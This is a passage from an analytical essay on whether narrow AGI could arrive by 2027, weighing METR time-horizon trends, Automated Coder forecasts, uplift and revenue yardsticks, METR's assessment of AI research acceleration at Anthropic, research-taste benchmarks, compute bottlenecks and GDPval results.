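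Forecasts of this kind have tended to be too cautious. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, extrapolated to a one-month horizon (167 working hours) somewhere between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubled every four months from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours, it would reach one month around the middle of 2027. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post from early 2026, a METR researcher wrote that software predictions made on January 14 for the whole year felt much too conservative within about a month.

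Growth may also speed up because AI now helps to build its successors. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's investigation at Anthropic found the company improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The second premise is therefore plausible, and it could be wrong in either direction. But suppose it is exactly right.

### Nine doublings

The best-known threshold for software is the replacement test of the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) calls an AI that passes this test at a leading AI company an "Automated Coder".

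To place such an AI on METR's chart, the forecasters have to decide what time horizon it would have. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was one year of work (about 2,000 hours) at 80% success.

From Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, that is a 500-fold increase, or nine doublings. At four months each, nine doublings take three years.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | 4 hours becomes, after one year | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
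|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 13 hours | 5.2 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 32 hours | 3 years |
| 89 days | 17 times | 69 hours | 2.2 years |
| 41 days | 500 times | 2,000 hours | 1 year |

The 4-hour figure is from the spring, and AI has improved since. If the trend held, the best 80% horizon in December 2026 would be around 16 hours. That would still leave seven doublings, and to fit into 2027 they would have to come about every 52 days, which is faster than any rate METR has measured.

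Anyone who expects an Automated Coder in 2027 on the basis of this chart therefore needs a lower threshold or a faster trend.

Nobody knows where the threshold is, so it is easy to propose a lower one. Kokotajlo cut his own estimate from three years of work to one after seeing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was, and that change alone moved the forecast about six months earlier. If the length of task AI can do keeps doubling every four months from 16 hours, the threshold could be no higher than about 128 hours, or a little over three weeks of work, for AI to reach it by the end of 2027. Someone could defend that figure on the grounds that few engineers work for a year on one task without dividing it up and showing colleagues the pieces, so a company might not need an AI that can.

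But nobody has measured performance on tasks as long as Kokotajlo's threshold. The longest task in the old test set behind the chart is no more than 30 hours, according to METR's note on its modelling assumptions (2026), and the threshold is more than 60 times longer than that. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, also extends METR's line to 2,000 hours. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours and cautions that the resulting dates don't predict when AI will replace a product.

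An Automated Coder also might not be a narrow AGI, since a company could prefer it to the engineers even if it couldn't do some of their tasks.

### A trend that speeds up

The other way to reach the threshold in time is for each doubling to take less time than the one before. Forecasters call this superexponential growth.

If the first doubling from 4 hours takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, nine doublings take about two years. For nine doublings to fit into one year, each later one would have to take about a third less time than the one before. That is an odd assumption, because it implies that the time horizon would become infinite less than two weeks after passing 2,000 hours.

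An AI that notices and repairs all its mistakes could in principle finish a task of any length, just as a person who can do two weeks of good work can usually do four. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thinks this has already begun for software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to verify. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) sets out his evidence.

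The tasks he has in mind are large, easy to check and don't need many new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. The AI first writes a large set of tests, then works on getting the program to pass them until its budget runs out. It still makes mistakes and bad decisions, but the tests expose most of them, and it can try again.

Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. That is about 20 times their horizon on METR's task set, and he thought a ratio of well over 100 was plausible. He had expected a ratio of about 4.

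He also tried it himself on two software projects that would have taken people between 3 and 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance from him, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or nearly matched a commercial program in some respects and fell short in others. It had bugs, missing features and poor code. On a different task, improving a piece of AI research that people had already optimised heavily, the AI made only a few days' to a bit over a week's progress, because it wasn't good at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue.

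This is the best evidence that a faster trend is possible, and it comes from real projects. It isn't yet enough to support the one-year forecast, for two reasons. First, Greenblatt expected reliability to lag far behind. He predicted that at the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks would be years to decades, but the 90% horizon only hours or days. Kokotajlo's threshold uses the 80% horizon, which could fall almost anywhere in between. Second, engineers spend much of their time on other kinds of work. Greenblatt thought the horizon on a random sample of the work inside an AI company was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. An AI's time horizon might therefore vary by a factor of 40 to 60 within one profession, depending on the task.

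### Clean tasks, and people new to the code

That variation is the main problem with the fourth premise. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists further differences from real work, which METR's researchers had pointed out. In METR's tasks, the AI doesn't have to deal with anyone else, it rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and its mistakes seldom do lasting damage. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

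Models that do better on METR's chart have generally been more useful to programmers too, and Kokotajlo and colleagues note that sales of coding agents rose sharply at about the same time as the scores. But a patch can pass every test and still be something no one would want in their code, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

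The comparison with humans also overstates the AI's abilities. METR's professionals have never seen the project before, so a "two-hour task" is what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might be much faster, by an estimated factor of up to ten according to Naam. If the difference is tenfold, Kokotajlo's threshold of a working year might be only five weeks of work for an engineer who already knows the project, which makes it look less extreme. The same adjustment also lowers the estimate of what the AI can do now.

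An average success rate can also include tasks that the AI always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again helps only with the mixed third. If an AI at the 80% threshold failed mostly on tasks it could never do, nearly one task in five would still need an engineer, and the company would find it hard to let all its engineers go.

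Software engineers also have to use a computer by looking at the screen, for example when they click through an app to see whether it works. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) found that time horizons for this kind of work are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of about two years. The same note mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, on which OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should roughly track hours of work, so task length may predict success less well outside METR's own set of tasks.

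### What happened inside OpenAI and Google

Until recently, people mostly argued about what real work might be like. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing how often its agents complete internal research tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart, and OpenAI released an update in November.

Naam uses these figures to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading about the level and growth of AI's abilities. The real tasks that AI completed with 80% success were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. (Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.) Estimates on METR's scale are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

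The difference in level weakens the forecasts less than it seems to. If an insider is ten times faster than METR's newcomers, then a factor of ten in the gap is only a difference in units. That leaves a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate. Kokotajlo's threshold is also on METR's scale, and it is as high as a year partly because real work is harder than the tests. Naam acknowledges that the forecasters had expected a gap.

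Slower growth would be much more serious, because no choice of units could account for it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives enough numbers for a rough check. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so their horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months.

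One can go further and draw METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month, treating each group of tasks as if it sat at the middle of its range:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents became able to do many more of the long tasks, but not much more dependable on the short ones. This pattern would explain why both sides feel the evidence supports them, though two points are very few for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well below the range of the data.

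Dependability matters more for replacing engineers, so this favours Naam. But as agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, and then the success rate would understate the progress. It's difficult to tell from outside how much researchers did this.

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. That last task is plainly software engineering, and the company has some of the best coding agents in the world. Since the agents failed at it three times out of four, they can't yet do nearly all the tasks in the field.

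### Why the forecasters added uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to agree with part of this criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, and the answer could change the forecast enormously.

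Their model works with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in the methods that use it. The forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. They had used time horizons for this, and in August they added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives.

Uplift is how many times faster engineers at an AI company work thanks to AI. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 as the threshold for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

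An advantage of this approach is that the forecast depends less on the choice of threshold than it would with time horizons. The full version of the model sets the threshold at 32 instead of 20, which delays the forecast by less than four months. With time horizons, raising the threshold from one month to ten years adds nearly seven doublings, or more than two years.

The weak spot is now the starting point. Anthropic's employees, in a survey from April 2026, gave answers that averaged a fourfold speed-up, while a METR study earlier in the year had found 1.04 to 1.2 times and warned that its figures were probably too low. The same formula gives very different dates depending on whom one believes:

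| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (top of METR's range) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's survey) | 3.5 months (from the surveys, adjusted) | May 2027 |

Only the last row gives a date in 2027, and it relies on the impressions of employees of the company that makes the tool. Lifland and colleagues think those employees probably overestimate their uplift. They add that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth rate much, which is fair, but it would still affect the starting point.

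OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the people on their team. This is closer to the replacement test than estimates of hours or speed are. For an Automated Coder, software teams would have to be willing to give up all their engineers. Three months is a short time and researchers aren't the same as engineers, but the question doesn't require converting hours or speed into replacement, and companies could easily repeat it every quarter.

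### Revenue as a third yardstick

The forecasters use revenue in the model as they use uplift, to set the effective compute at which an Automated Coder should arrive. This ties the milestone to sales instead of a test score or a speed-up.

Sales are attractive as evidence because firms will eventually stop buying an agent that is brilliant on clean benchmark tasks but useless on messy ones. Sales have grown very fast. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, and the company's total revenue had been growing about tenfold a year into the $10 billion range.

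But revenue can grow because more firms hear about the product, even if its abilities haven't changed, and it can stall because a competitor cuts prices. Tenfold annual growth also can't last long, since three more years of it would turn $10 billion into $10 trillion. So revenue is probably the least informative of the three yardsticks about what an AI can do, though it is the hardest to overstate through wishful thinking.

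Kokotajlo got quite similar dates from all three methods, and the forecasters find this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less encouraging because the methods are not independent. The same few people chose the inputs for each, and Kokotajlo set his doubling time for uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt.

Each forecaster then weighted the methods to reach an overall forecast for an Automated Coder, on the assumption that companies go as fast as they technically can:

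| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In April, Kokotajlo's median had been mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. The three forecasters share a model and most of their evidence, but their medians still differ by up to more than two years, and only one of them thinks an Automated Coder is more likely than not by the end of 2027.

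Kokotajlo's overall median is also six months earlier than the May 2028 date he gets from the simple uplift formula. The formula keeps the doubling time fixed at five months, but he and his colleagues expect it to shrink somewhat as AI improves. The case for 2027 depends heavily on that expectation, because at a constant pace AI would reach neither his time-horizon threshold nor his uplift threshold within the year.

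## Whether AI that does AI research shortens the wait

Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to speed up because AI is taking over more of the research that improves AI. Full recursive self-improvement would mean that AI could design its successors without human help.

AI research matters here for two reasons. It is a field of work, like law or medicine, so an AI might master it by the end of 2027. And if AI makes AI research faster, systems for other fields might arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Either could happen without the other, because AI can speed up research as an assistant long before it can do the whole job, and an AI that could do the whole job might still progress slowly if it had too few chips for its experiments.

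### The job of an AI researcher

AI researchers choose problems, design experiments, write and run code, and interpret the results. People in the field call the judgement this takes "research taste".

The AI Futures Project's threshold for AI research is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. An Automated Coder, by contrast, only has to replace the programmers.

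A Superhuman AI Researcher has to meet a higher standard than competent professional work, so a narrow AGI for AI research could arrive first. But a Superhuman AI Researcher, like an Automated Coder, could still be poor at some parts of the job.

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as they had a few years earlier. Tom's Hardware adds that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, and that Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

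Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold increase in merged code still implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double the time they spend on everything else, so they would need only twice as much code. Since they merged eight times as much, the extra code must be replacing some of the other work.

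This assumes that each line of code is as useful as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One reader of Kwa's note replied that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A better way to find out whether AI speeds up research is to measure how fast the models improve. METR staff did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

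According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, METR's access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trains its models, spending on AI agents, and surveys of staff. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some especially sensitive topics.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

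METR attributes most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which would have been an obvious alternative explanation, but it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, because the estimates came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

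The share credited to AI is much less certain than the doubling itself. METR could compute the growth in scores from a series of models, but it had to use judgement to divide the credit, and outsiders can't check most of what went into that judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map.

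The doubling may also overstate the real improvement, because the index uses tasks that are easy to verify. And growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is just a return to normal.

Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This is consistent with METR's estimate, since some of the doubling has other causes. But METR reviewed the August report and found that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

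The investigation is evidence that AI can't yet do the whole job of AI research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### How the forecasters got to 2027

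Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast. Lifland and colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming that companies and governments don't deliberately slow progress much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

They began by estimating how much faster AI alone was making progress at Anthropic, and got 1.7 times. One can get this figure by taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. It is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when the threshold would follow:

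| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its research tasks are | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

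The earliest date deserves the least weight. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. Keeping only the simulations that match this speedup assumes that the model is sound and that the speedup was just an unlikely outcome. But such a large mismatch may also mean that the model is wrong. The forecasters looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion.

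The straight extrapolations are more persuasive because they don't need progress to accelerate. But several rely on figures from Anthropic, and METR's estimate of the company's pace was the biggest single influence on the new forecast. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, which METR would not find surprising, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. According to Mowshowitz, that is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, so it would give little reason to move a forecast to 2027.

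Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly. He thinks the companies' statements had already implied a speed-up of this size, and that people who were shocked by the report had been underestimating the speed-up. He adds that the estimates could be wrong and that progress could run into bottlenecks.

### Choosing experiments and reading the results

The dates in the table depend heavily on research taste, which forecasters had to guess until recently. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it directly in *TasteVal*.

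They split each project between two workers to separate judgement from coding ability. The researcher, either a person or the AI under test, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. The researcher then decides what to try next. The project ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts.

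Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the AI with the best expert attempt. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An AI that needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours gets a "compute multiplier" of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, down from every 14 months before then.

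The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' scores, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and this rate hasn't increased. The two findings are consistent if the later hours of a project add little. Suppose an expert's score barely rises after the first 20 hours. An AI that does slightly better early on will then match the expert's final score in half the time, even if its own final score is only a little higher. So a multiplier of 2.3 is a real saving for a lab that is short of chips, but it doesn't mean that the AI's discoveries are 2.3 times as good.

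TasteVal also gives the researcher a fixed problem and a reliable score to improve, and real researchers often have neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. But a drop of about half is reason enough not to apply the headline figure to all AI research.

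Claude Fable 5.1 was also worse than the best experts at interpreting results. Those experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

None of the 540 final AI submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human submissions. Of the human submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Apparently, either the tasks don't call for invention or 40 hours of chip time isn't enough for it, so the comparison can't show whether AI is less inventive than people.

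### Deciding what to work on

Setting direction is the part of the job that TasteVal leaves out, and AI does much worse on the tests that cover it.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how well these anticipated the papers that people published in 2026. The proposals' ideas matched those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The agents often picked the same problems as people but seldom the same concrete approaches.

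Expert reviewers who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the unmatched ones lowest, which suggests that these weren't just good ideas nobody had had yet.

The result is weaker evidence about the best systems, because at least four of the six models were small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. People writing in 2026 could also read one another's new work, which the agents couldn't. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, on judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. It agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, Fable's score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

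When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's settings from August, the median forecast for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But they had to assume that AI's ability to choose problems improves as fast as its ability to choose experiments. If it improves more slowly, a lab could automate most of its research in 2027 and still need people to choose the problems.

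### Why many more researchers may add little

Suppose a lab's researchers design 100 experiments a month, which is all its chips can run. If AI lets the researchers design 1,000, the chips can still run only 100, so the lab gains nothing from the other 900 unless it can tell in advance which experiments are worth running.

Real labs have some room to adapt. They can run smaller experiments, analyse each result more carefully or make their code more efficient. How much this helps is perhaps the biggest disagreement about self-improving AI, and simple formulas show why. Let *R* be the amount of research labour and *C* the amount of compute, each set to 1 at the start. Progress might depend on them in any of these ways:

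- If labour can't replace compute at all, progress is whichever of *R* and *C* is smaller.
- If it can replace compute to a limited extent, progress might be 2 / (1/*R* + 1/*C*).
- If it can replace compute more easily, progress might be √(*RC*).

With compute fixed at 1, extra labour has these effects:

| Research labour | No replacement | Limited replacement | Easier replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
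| 2 times | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 12 times | 1 | 1.85 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1.98 | 10 |

With limited replacement, Anthropic's employees could be right that they are 12 times as productive even though the company's progress is less than twice as fast. That is close to the speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues infer. The company would also have had most of the benefit already, because adding AI researchers could never more than double its rate of progress. With easier replacement, a speed-up of 1.7 needs only about 2.9 times as much labour, and 100 times as much labour would make progress ten times as fast. A speed-up of 1.7 is therefore compatible with either a plateau or an explosion in the rate of progress.

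Employees' reports are a poor way to decide between the two. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, if taken literally, would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

Compute isn't fixed, since companies keep buying chips. Better research taste also works like extra compute, because a lab that wastes fewer experiments gets more from the same hardware. If labour rose 12-fold and taste made compute go 2.3 times as far, the formula for limited replacement would give almost 4 times the progress. METR found nothing like that at Anthropic, so if the formula is roughly right, either the employees' estimate or TasteVal's multiplier overstates what AI adds to real research.

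METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or better algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is the most relevant outside evidence on this question, but METR isn't confident in it because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding.

Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so AI has to add more to research than the growing difficulty takes away. In a calculation that Jaffe and Sherburn cite, Tom Cunningham and colleagues find that each extra point on the ECI must raise research effort by about 17% for progress to sustain itself. They estimate the actual increase at about 9%, leaving out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn find that including taste would probably close the gap in a lab that AI runs entirely. It would not close the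 gap if people still received a third of the research spending and experiments took more than about 30%. A self-sustaining speed-up may therefore have to wait until AI can do nearly the whole job.

### Google's figures and other explanations

Google DeepMind published less dramatic figures in October, in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article, the company surveyed 12 senior staff and found no significant overall speed-up of its research from AI. An internal index of 92 tests had grown about 30% faster since April, but the difference could have been due to chance.

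A 30% increase is at the bottom of METR's range, so the contrast with Anthropic is smaller than it sounds. The companies might also differ in how good their internal models are or in how much they use them.

AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of code changes. That is good evidence that AI couldn't do the job alone, but poor evidence about speed, since a person who corrects one line of an AI-written change may finish much sooner than someone working without AI. The share of changes that agents handled completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If it kept growing by the same factor every five months, it would still be just under half in December 2027.

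Google's leaders have used a more excited tone than the report. That same month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto a path of recursive self-improvement. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called such improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Both men may have had newer models in mind, but they gave no measurements that could replace October's.

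Argon scored above Google DeepMind's usual trend, and the company attributed this to more investment and compute. Larger models could similarly explain some of Anthropic's gains. In April, Claude Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's earlier trend, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was back on it. If AI had made all of Anthropic's research faster, later models would likely have benefited too. A single jump looks more like the effect of something particular to Mythos Preview, such as its size.

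Mowshowitz thinks this reading is valid for the public models but says the unreleased models rule it out. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Their scores support a lasting rise in the pace, and METR's finding about training compute is evidence against model size as the main cause.

New training methods may also have caused the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers can introduce such a method only once. If it caused much of the speed-up, the pace of progress could level off even while AI writes nearly all the code.

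### How much sooner other fields would benefit

Even a real and lasting speed-up might not be enough to bring another field's narrow AGI into 2027. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a system for legal research was three years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025. At twice that pace it would take 18 months and miss the deadline. At three times that pace, the top of METR's range, it would arrive at the end of December.

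Forecasters can also easily count the speed-up from AI twice. A trend measured during 2026 already includes whatever help AI gave that year, so a forecaster who extends it into 2027 should add only the speed-up from any additional help.

A Superhuman AI Researcher could provide that acceleration, but the amount of progress in 2027 would depend heavily on the month it arrived. Suppose progress runs at twice the old pace until then and at ten times the old pace (an illustrative figure) afterwards. The year would contain six years' worth of progress at the old pace if the researcher arrived on July 1, but two years and eight months' worth if it arrived on December 1. Several of the forecasters' methods give dates late in the year, which would leave little time for other fields to benefit.

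Lifland and colleagues nonetheless give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such a system would go well beyond narrow AGI, covering law, office work and most other fields at once. Expecting it so soon requires believing that AI research will speed up sharply during 2027 and that the gains will carry over to other kinds of work. METR's estimate supports the first belief better than the second, because it covers only well-specified tasks. A faster lab can produce its next model sooner, but it still needs a way to tell good legal advice from bad before it can train the model to give good advice.

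## Whether messy work will hold systems back

The difficulty of telling good legal advice from bad is one instance of the main argument against narrow AGI arriving in most fields within a year. A checkable task is one whose result a person or a program can judge right or wrong quickly and cheaply. A messy task has unclear goals, many parties or slow feedback, which makes success hard to judge. The argument goes like this:

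1. AI improves fastest at checkable tasks.
2. Most jobs consist largely of messy tasks.
3. Skill at checkable tasks spreads only partly to messy ones.
4. AI's competence across whole fields will therefore lag behind its best scores, and in most fields it won't reach a professional's level by the end of 2027.

Even if the three premises are true, we can't tell from them how long the lag is. A six-month lag might still allow a 2027 arrival, but a ten-year lag would not. The argument therefore depends on how fast AI is improving at messy work.

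### How much of a job has to be messy

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers this the best case for doubting that AGI is close. He says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, that METR and many others have found dense feedback to be the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest. Mathematics and coding both fit this pattern. But AI companies have also worked harder on coding than on any other skill, because programmers are expensive and because better coding speeds up AI research. If that effort explains much of the progress, a company that concentrated on accounting might bring AI's accounting skills up to the same level sooner than the feedback pattern suggests.

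Wiblin illustrates the second premise with a chief executive, who has to decide what to pay attention to and may never find out whether a decision was right. Few jobs are as messy, and a translator's is much tidier, but the argument requires only part of a job to be messy. An AI accountant that filed perfect tax returns but couldn't work out what a muddled client was worried about would fall short of the working definition, even if such conversations took up only one day a week.

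Tests of AI can provide more evidence on the third premise than on the others. Work can be messy because its quality is hard to judge, the instructions are incomplete, other people are involved, or the results take months to appear. Few tests include all four difficulties, and AI handles some of them much better than others.

### Set tasks in 44 occupations

The cleanest of these tests is *GDPval*, which OpenAI released in autumn 2025 (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request for a product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, often with reference files. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

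For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human 47.6% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

But the later graders were AI systems. OpenAI's original automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). A grader can agree with experts that often and still be too generous to new models. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that an AI judge on a different test ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated the success of the two newest ones by factors of 2.3 and 2.9.

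Models may also have become familiar with the public tasks. When the data vendor Mercor wrote new tasks in the same style, Fable 5's score fell from 78.6% to 65.3% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 85.6% to 62.9%. Harder tasks could explain a general drop, but Opus 5 also went from seven points ahead of Fable 5 to two points behind, which suggests that its public score overstated its ability.

AI has clearly improved a lot at this kind of work. The larger problem is that GDPval gives the AI everything it needs in the prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people at work often have to find out what the task is, and they found models did worse with less context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that require communication between people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on such tests wouldn't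 mean AI could automate a digital profession from end to end.

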